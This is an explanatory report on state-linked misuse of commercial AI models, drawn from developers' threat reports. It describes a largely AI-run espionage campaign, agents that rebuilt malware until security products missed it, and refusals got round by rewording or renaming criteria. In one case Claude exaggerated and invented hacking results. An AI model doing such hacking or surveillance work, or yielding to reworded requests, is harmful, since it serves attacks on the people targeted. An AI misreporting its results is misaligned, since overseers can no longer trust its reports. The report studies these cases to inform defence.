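# State-linked misuse of commercial AI models, as documented in developers' threat reports

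## How AI developers detect and attribute state-linked misuse

State-linked misuse of commercial AI models occurs when people who work for a government, work under contract to one, or appear to serve its aims use services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in ways that break the developers' rules. These people have asked the models to debug malicious software, write phishing emails (messages that trick someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file), compile files on dissidents and draft propaganda. Most of what the public knows about this misuse comes from threat reports, in which a company describes misuse it found and stopped on its own services. OpenAI and Microsoft published the first of these reports in February 2024, and Google and Anthropic followed in 2025.

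"Linked" covers several different relationships with a state. The most direct is a state body using the model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a local state security bureau in China whose staff used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. A contractor may do almost identical work for pay, as Anthropic suspects of GTG-14022, another Chinese producer of briefings for officials (GTG, for Generative Threat Group, is the company's label for an actor it has caught misusing AI). A sympathiser promotes a government's line without instructions, which is hard to establish because it means showing that nobody gave any. One person in Kenya used Claude to write batches of 50 posts praising a cabinet minister. Anthropic found no government involvement, but the person did the same for retail brands and may have been working for a client.

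Living in a hostile state or speaking its language does not make a criminal state-linked. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), investigators tied a Russian-speaking malware developer to criminal groups because the developer's accounts posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. The coding requests alone would not have shown whether the developer was a criminal or a spy, since both want to steal passwords and avoid antivirus software. Anthropic now considers technical sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation.

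### The reports since 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five hacking groups, all already known to Microsoft, had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes the groups in more detail, while OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) briefly describes what the groups asked the models to do.

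| Group | State link, according to Microsoft | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard (also APT28, Fancy Bear) | Russian military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165 | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet (also Kimsuky) | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; phishing text; reading about published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, with a probable connection to the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; app and web code; ways to avoid detection |
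| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation, probably for deceiving targets |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies and public figures; fixing code |

The groups reportedly gained little from the models. OpenAI said its models offered only "limited, incremental" help with malicious hacking tasks beyond what ordinary tools provided, and Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine. Neither company had found a significant attack that relied on the models. Later reports would call this little "uplift", meaning what an actor achieves with AI beyond what it would have achieved without it.

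OpenAI soon widened its reporting to influence operations, which are efforts to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind them. It published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) in May 2024. By October, when it published *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), it had counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) came out in January 2025 and drew on research done over the course of 2024, according to a spokesperson quoted by TechTarget. Google had found advanced persistent threats, or APTs (skilled, long-running hacking groups, often state-backed), from more than 20 countries using Gemini. It judged that they were working faster but had not gained new capabilities.

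Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that ran attacks largely through AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of actions with little human direction between steps. That same month, Google (2025) reported a shift from using AI for productivity gains to deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations. As of February 2026, Google had not seen state-backed groups achieve a breakthrough that changed the overall threat. Anthropic's September 2026 report is much broader than the 2024 disclosure, covering dozens of actors in seven fields, from hacking to weapons design. In most of its hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation instead of answering questions about it.

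### From a flag to a ban

Detection usually starts automatically, with classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of prohibited use. They block some requests and flag others for attention. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. The text placed the work at a military research institute, so staff investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude.

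Google and Microsoft can also start from known attackers. Both already track hacking groups to protect their other products, and Google checks Gemini accounts against the technical signals it holds on those groups. Its analysts then review the prompts with help from language models. The 2024 disclosure began in much the same way. Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, told OpenAI about activity it had seen coming from infrastructure the attackers were known to use. Most of the attribution is then done before anyone reads a prompt, but the method finds only groups that someone already tracks.

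Some cases begin with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows the Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led to the Kenyan account.

Human investigators then have to interpret requests that are mostly routine. Millions of people translate text, repair code and build websites, and OpenAI describes a "gray zone" in which the same prompt could be innocent or not. Some actors deliberately keep their requests ambiguous. Google has described one group, UNC2814, telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor so that its research on software flaws would look legitimate. Investigators therefore look at behaviour over time and across accounts. In one cluster of Korean-language accounts, OpenAI noticed that each account kept to a single technical task and that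 many were active only in narrow windows of time.

Developers also compare their findings with outside research, as in two cases from OpenAI's October 2025 report. One cluster of Chinese-language accounts overlapped with hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described. At least one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which ties the account to a particular operation. A Korean-language cluster resembled a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. Its language, working hours and themes were consistent with North Korea, but many people share a language and a time zone, and OpenAI declined to make its own attribution.

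Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an activity, usually given with low, medium or high confidence. Anthropic does not assign probabilities to these levels, so they are best read as a ranking. Users sometimes reveal who they are. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to access Claude, but then repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. Anthropic checked these details against branded footers in the users' documents and against public sources.

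The company then bans the accounts and often shares indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as web domains or file signatures that let others recognise the same attacker. In 2024, Microsoft committed to notifying other AI providers when it saw a threat actor using their services. Published details can also help other companies recognise an attacker. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI recognised it as the work of an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. Outsiders can test indicators more easily than the rest of a threat report, because a security team can search its own logs for a domain but cannot see the attacker's prompts.

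### What a developer sees

An AI developer normally holds a user's prompts, the model's answers, and account data such as sign-up details and IP addresses. These records are unusually direct evidence of intent. A social media company tends to discover an influence operation when its posts are already circulating, while an AI developer such as Anthropic may see the operators choosing targets and writing the staff manual.

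Threat reports are better evidence of what actors tried to do than of what they achieved, because developers see much less of what happens outside their own products. OpenAI could not verify anything that the Russian-speaking malware developer did outside ChatGPT. Anthropic loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live, so it relies on public traces and other companies' data to judge how far the content spread, using a six-step measure called the Breakout Scale. In a Malaysian case, the operators' dashboard recorded millions of views for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not confirm the figure, which the operators had reason to inflate because they were selling a service.

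A single company also sees only part of an actor's AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who used, or tried to use, both OpenAI's models and those of another American laboratory in connection with a surveillance operation. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) described threat activity as seldom limited to one platform. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and their developers cannot see that use. One China-based researcher who used Claude to build air-defence targeting software was also running a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could see the connection between the two but not everything the second model did.

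Even account data can be misleading. Hackers using stolen access keys appear in the records as the legitimate customer. Resellers mix many users' traffic, and some business services operate under "zero data retention", which the virology platform used to hide its content.

### GTG-14010: a low-confidence attribution

Anthropic saw a great deal of GTG-14010's activity but could not confidently identify the user. The user worked in Chinese and was interested in Uyghurs living in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, and some of those in Syria had joined units of the new Syrian Army that the Chinese government designates as terrorist.

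The actor used tools separate from Claude to extract messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles in Chinese, matching identities across platforms and noting who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. The actor then approached people who might have access to the armed units and offered to pay for reports on those units. The actor did not know Arabic, so Claude wrote the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked for mistakes that could expose the deception. Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

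Several details point towards Chinese state security. The targets, who included Uyghur diaspora journalists as well as fighters, match its priorities. Claude formatted the results for delivery up a reporting chain. The most telling detail is that the actor singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic reasons that only someone coordinating with security services inside China could use that leverage. This is a good argument about what the profiles were for, but it is weaker as proof that the coordination existed, since a freelancer hoping to sell the profiles would collect the same information.

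The actor also behaved like a supplier, drafting bids for surveillance platforms and writing brochures for bureau-level government clients. This supports Anthropic's low-confidence conclusion that the actor was a contractor working on behalf of state security, not a state security organ acting directly. Anthropic does not express the same low confidence when it calls the operation "government-aligned".

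Anthropic does not explain the low rating, but its published account has clear gaps. It names no client, contract or company. A brochure shows that its author wanted government customers but does not establish that the author had any, and the only link between the sales material and the recruitment in Syria is that the same actor worked on both. Anthropic had more evidence in other cases. It gave medium confidence to the contractor judgement on GTG-14022, where it saw a daily production line with its own operating manual and briefings that recommended action by specific ministries. For GTG-14021, the group of cases that includes the state security bureau, the evidence included queries to a government surveillance database and a manual on AI use written for the bureau's staff.

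Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic cites no independent investigation of GTG-14010, but in the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner had separately confirmed who the people were.

### Which cases reach the public

Companies choose which cases to publish, so the number of published cases doesn't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, and Microsoft picked its five groups to illustrate techniques it wanted the industry to track. A rise from five reported actors to several dozen probably reflects some combination of more misuse, more investigators and a lower bar for publication.

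Google's first report comes closer to a survey, because its analysts examined how much each group they tracked used Gemini. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and Iranian actors accounted for three quarters of all use by influence operations. These figures cover only known groups' use of one company's product, so they cannot show whether Russian hackers, who made limited use of Gemini, were avoiding AI or using other AI tools.

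The companies also have a stake in how readers interpret the cases. Each wants its safeguards to look effective. Google stressed that attempts to get round Gemini's controls failed, and OpenAI included in a misuse report its estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. OpenAI also ties its reporting to "democratic AI" and to its submission on the American government's AI plan. In its 2026 report, Anthropic presents espionage cases and also accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities. These interests don't make the cases false, but they give more weight to admissions that reflect badly on the company, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude refused to write a report for Chinese police work and then, after another prompt, named ten private citizens to target for "control".

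### What a ban can and cannot stop

A ban works best against an operation that needs the model every day. Losing Claude left the GTG-14010 actor without interpretation in the middle of conversations, at least until another account or model could replace it. Such a switch may not take long. The operator of the virology platform returned within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026, and a propagandist in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 accounts.

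GTG-50027 was a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who worked with Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile operators. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice traffic, and can recognise a speaker's voice after a change of SIM card. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the dossier component.

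Claude helped the consultant with engineering but did not write the dossiers. The finished platform runs local models on the service's premises and needs no connection to Anthropic, so the ban ended Claude's help but did not shut down the deployed system.

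## Case reports of hacking, spying and surveillance

### GTG-1002, the campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and published its findings two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG-10002 in its September 2026 report), but does not explain how the company identified the group.

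The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude divided each attack into technical tasks and passed them to other instances of itself, which ran ordinary security tools. The system targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

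| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding weaknesses | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the step from testing to attack |
| Moving through networks | Collected login credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
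| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final selection |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack so that it could resume after a break | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting the contents of a database, and a person reviewed the results for five to twenty minutes.

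Anthropic estimates from the volume, speed and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At the peak, requests arrived several times a second, too fast for a person to type, so software must have been sending them to Claude. The percentage is harder to assess because Anthropic does not say what it counted. Claude probably carried out a very high share of the individual actions, but it made few of the important decisions, since people chose the targets and approved each escalation.

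Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so its estimate of a 10 to 20 percent human share leaves out any checking the operators did elsewhere and may be too low.

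### The dispute over the campaign

Security researchers objected within days. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made speculative claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, but it had published no indicators of compromise from the campaign. The lack of verifiable evidence is the most serious objection, because it leaves Anthropic as the only public source for almost everything in the case.

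Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, told Ars Technica that the attackers were not inventing anything. Anthropic largely agrees about the tools, having found that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs and put its own effort into connecting them to Claude. They disagree about how much that matters. Anthropic expected the method to spread because the parts were easy to obtain, and in September 2026 it reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, helped by freely downloadable attack frameworks.

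Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. He asked why models would obey these attackers 90 percent of the time when other users get refusals and made-up answers. Part of the answer is that Claude gave the attackers made-up answers too. The figure is also Claude's share of all the work attempted, including work that failed, and the operation failed against most of its targets.

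The day after publishing its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic corrected one error in the web summary, which had put the peak at "thousands of requests per second". The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic's 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several other hacking cases, which partly answers the complaint about evidence, but not for GTG-1002.

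### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi campaign

GTG-20006 is one of the cases with published indicators. Anthropic considers this actor consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the actor's plans, reconnaissance and live attacks, so some may not have been victims. Most of the organisations were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

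In confirmed thefts, the actor copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the vision system apart to learn its design and suppliers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts in an operation that targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

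GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage, and its use of Claude for malware worries Anthropic most. Security companies normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their programs, which forces the attackers to write new ones. GTG-20006 set up AI agents that monitored whether a security product recognised one of its tools, then altered and rebuilt the tool until the product no longer detected it. People still made each targeting decision, but otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Anthropic argues that such a system could, "at least in theory", outpace defenders, but it gives no figures for how often or how quickly the rebuilding worked.

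The actor also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, which showed them fake prompts offering malware. It used stolen guest records to identify people connected with Ukraine.

Microsoft (2026) described this hotel campaign on 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic did, under the name CaptiveCrunch. It attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard because the two share techniques and kinds of victim. Both companies describe malware that poses as a cloud synchronisation service and tools that stop a victim's security software from updating. Microsoft had not yet established how the attackers got into the hotel networks, but it suspected access to services that many venues share. The three Wi-Fi companies in Anthropic's report would explain such access.

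Microsoft's support for the AI findings is more limited. It reports that Storm-2945 used AI in "a significant portion" of the operations but names no model. Its only technical evidence is a password-stealing script whose tidy style and thorough comments suggest that a model may have helped write it. Microsoft also saw the attackers revise their main program rapidly. An automatic rebuilding system could explain this, but so could busy human programmers, and Microsoft does not describe such a system. It also does not mention the thefts from drone companies.

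The two accounts are not fully independent either, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. Outsiders can still check Microsoft's technical evidence, because it published the domains, network addresses and file signatures. Another security company, ReliaQuest, had also reported part of the same activity on 23 July. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that the hotel campaign happened and that its techniques resemble those of a known Russian group, but they have only Anthropic's account of the self-repairing malware.

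### GTG-10007, an espionage case with student hackers

Anthropic also calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation. The people behind it were Chinese speakers, probably living in Changsha, and two were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, shops and government agencies. It took bulk student data from an education technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also ran a programme to find flaws in security products that their makers didn't know about. For each suspected flaw, the group wrote code to exploit it and tested the code on a copy of the product in a lab. One automated workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic names neither the products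 nor the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws were real or serious.

Two parts of the operation resemble the work of an intelligence service. Claude agents surveyed the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule to collect public material such as military doctrine and American defence contracts, and the group's software summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic considers this collection aligned with the priorities of the Chinese state.

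Yet according to Anthropic, the group carried out its hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. This fits poorly with state espionage abroad. A Chinese intelligence service would have little obvious reason to make students break into a Chinese retailer, whereas students practising for a hacking job, or criminals seeking data to sell, might well start with nearby companies. Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Both statements can be true if the automated system took those records without a person directing it, but Anthropic does not say that this happened.

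Anthropic identifies no government client, contract or tasking for GTG-10007, and gives no confidence level for a state link. On this evidence, the group is state-linked only in the loosest sense, because some of what it collected would interest the Chinese state. The students may have been working for a contractor, hoping to impress one, or building a stock of exploits to sell. The evidence for a state link is much stronger for GTG-20006, whose targets match Russia's war aims and which resembles a group that outside researchers have studied for years.

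### What Google saw and what it inferred

Google's evidence about state-backed hackers comes partly from Gemini accounts and partly from attacks and malware that it investigates elsewhere. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how several groups used Gemini:

- APT31, a Chinese group, had Gemini analyse software weaknesses and draw up plans for testing specific American targets.
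- UNC795, also Chinese, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions.
- APT42, which works for the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to win that person's attention.
- UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters, researched job roles and salaries at defence and security companies.

Google came closest to connecting prompts with an attack in the case of UNC6418, which it has not attributed to any state. UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. The messages focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The connection is looser for TEMP.Hex, a group based in China that researched people in Pakistan and whose later campaign included similar targets there.

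The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that the Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up development of a program for managing a fleet of network devices. The program passed traffic through three devices in a row and supported home routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. An ordinary VPN usually needs only one such step, so Google inferred that the tool was probably meant to run a relay network that hides where attacks come from. That inference is sensible, but Google does not report an attack that used the finished network.

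APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts asking an AI model to analyse published software flaws one after another and check whether sample attack code worked. Google does not name the model. It believes the group now has a larger arsenal of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. The number of prompts is good evidence of a deliberate effort, but Google does not report how many of the exploits worked or whether APT45 used any on a real victim.

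With malware, Google often has to infer from the code whether attackers used a language model. It found two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations, and it links those attacks to Russia. Both programs are padded with harmless, useless code, apparently to make them look innocent. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. CANFAIL contains comments identifying which blocks are never used, and a person trying to hide something would be unlikely to write such comments. Google concludes that a language model generated the padding. This is probably correct, but Google did not see the prompts and cannot say which model the attackers used or how much of the remaining code a person wrote.

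Samples of the HONESTCUE malware request code from Gemini while running, so the use of AI is certain. But Google cannot connect the samples to any known group and suspects that a single developer or small team is still testing the idea, so the case adds no evidence about states.

SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarises Google's September 2026 findings, which include a Chinese group's experiments with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. Another Chinese group, APT24, used Gemini for propaganda and at every stage of its attacks. It also researched how to pass leaked data anonymously to journalists and influencers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers a case Google described in November. The fact that the attackers spoke Russian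 does not show that they worked for the Russian state.

### Surveillance desks in China

The surveillance cases involve much less technical skill. In the case Anthropic calls GTG-14020, one operator used Claude to do the work of an office of analysts monitoring religious groups. The subjects included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans as an "evil cult". Some of the people monitored were senior public figures and others were private citizens.

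Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages, then filled in Chinese-language templates covering each person's activities relating to China, any scandals, and their *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a term Communist Party officials use for leverage over someone. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings.

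Anthropic links the desk to the Chinese government mainly because the targets match official priorities and the documents follow the format of internal state security papers. One user also disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic says that a unit that once had many teams of analysts now needs only one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month. Its detailed account does not explain how it learned the unit's earlier size. The number of dossiers also does not show whether they were accurate or whether officials acted on them.

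GTG-14021 covers three operations with closer ties to identified types of state body. In the first, a city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to monitor public opinion and report daily on sensitive incidents. The accounts it tracked included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China to a large audience abroad. In the second, a student at a police academy used Claude to assign ten private citizens to categories of "control". Some were to be stopped from taking complaints to the authorities, some summoned for coercive "talks", and some placed under close surveillance of their movements and communications.

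The third operation belonged to the local state security bureau whose staff wrote briefings on dissidents abroad. Its reports treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and called major human rights organisations hostile forces. The bureau also asked Claude for practical details of overseas events, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic regards this operation as the most serious of the three because someone would need such details before sending people to an event, but it does not report that anyone went. Organisers often publish march routes, so the requests are stronger evidence of the bureau's intentions than of Claude helping it uncover secrets.

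### Refusals that held and refusals that failed

Gemini refused to help UNC795 create capabilities that broke Google's rules, though the group still got help with other tasks. Claude also refused several of the most severe requests in the GTG-14010 case.

In other cases, such as the police academy student's request, Claude refused only at first. In another of the three GTG-14021 operations, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. The GTG-1002 operators deceived Claude into taking part in their attack, which Anthropic noticed only after it had gone on long enough to trigger the company's detection systems.

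Two Iranian cases suggest that refusals work best when a request openly states a harmful purpose. One actor, GTG-30006, was building malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of its direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent on the rest of the project, and the actor ended up with a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic publishes no comparable count for its other cases, so this figure cannot be taken as a general refusal rate.

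The other case, GTG-34007, involved two units that Anthropic links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude refused when they explicitly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it helped with many of their requests for surveillance software, which can look like ordinary programming. By the time Anthropic banned the units' 16 accounts, one unit had released a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

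## Influence operations and North Korean job fraud: cases with outside evidence

Outsiders can check more of what AI developers report about influence operations and North Korean job fraud than about most hacking cases. Influence operations leave public posts, and job fraud leaves employers' records and court files.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020. It rates an influence operation by where its content spreads, not by how much content there is or whether anyone believes it.

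| Category | How far the content spread | Example, as rated by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Kenyan posts praising a cabinet minister |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community across several | Malaysian network of about a thousand fake accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Iranian propaganda bodies (GTG-34001) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) |
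| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent figures | Russian front research centre in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | None of the cases below |

Most operations stay near the bottom of the scale. None of the first five that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo said at the time that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

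The ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

### Russian radio and state-media desks

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group created and funded in 2017. Anthropic links the operator to Politology, a former Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

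Claude turned the operator's pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts. It also wrote staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. But Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them.

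Anthropic chose Category Four because the station broadcast the content every day and local news outlets carried it. The broadcasts alone are weak grounds for that rating, since Wagner had founded the station and Anthropic gave only Category Two to an Iranian exile group that relied on its own television and radio channels. Coverage by other local outlets is a better reason.

GTG-24015 covers four accounts whose users supplied Claude's output to Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. An employee of a state broadcaster had Claude write screen captions and voiceover scripts, and Anthropic confirmed that some of this material aired.

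Outsiders can check part of this case because Anthropic matched Claude's text to published items. One Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and a post by Sputnik Africa on X matched Claude's output word for word. Anthropic says state media gave its influence cases their widest real reach. That is probably true, given the size of those broadcasters, but Anthropic has no audience figures for the Claude-written broadcasts and does not know what share of the outlets' output came from Claude.

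### Iranian propaganda bodies and Chinese police

The three Iranian operations in GTG-34001 worked for named state propaganda institutions, including one under the culture ministry and a "cognitive warfare" command room in a Mashhad seminary. They used Claude to help write doctrine manuals, design personas and adapt government bulletins into six languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one operation attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings.

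Anthropic rated the operation Category Three after finding its content on several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guard on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service. The operators planned to work in 20 languages, but the Eitaa channels served Persian speakers in Iran. These findings are good evidence of a large propaganda office but much weaker evidence of foreign influence.

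In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who was documenting what the user called "cyber special operations". In October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other status reports described 300 operators in one province and experiments with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams used those models.

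Investigators could check some of the campaign. They found an unusual Japanese hashtag named in the report on several sites, alongside attacks on Takaichi. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most popular of the YouTube videos had four views. By the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had over 300 shares or comments.

But the unit also tried to frighten and silence critics, which the Breakout Scale does not measure. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported a campaign matching that description in 2023. A death hoax can intimidate its victim even if only the victim and a few friends see it.

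### A front research centre and seven fake journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two more successful cases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that OpenAI rated the Russian case 5 and the Iranian case 4.

The Russian group ran the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank headed by an invented woman called Mia Clark. The local researchers it hired wrote most of the centre's material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. It also circulated a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology but did not attribute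 the operation to any Russian agency.

The main reason for the high rating is an episode in Peru, which NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes in detail. In reports written with ChatGPT, the operators said they had posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The outside reporting is very important because the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

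The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, which anyone can join and where staff do not review posts before publication, but Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the personas, according to NBC News. OpenAI thought the operation looked like a commercial one working for a client but did not identify the client, so the link to the Iranian state is unproven.

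### Existing audiences or better text

These cases suggest that an operation's reach depends more on the outlets and accounts that carry its content than on AI-written text. The clearest evidence involves Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six posts are a small sample, and their wording differed, but they all came from the same model and prompt.

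The fake Iranian journalists' articles appeared in outlets with real audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the same operation's batches of social media comments drew few likes or replies. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI thought both October operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

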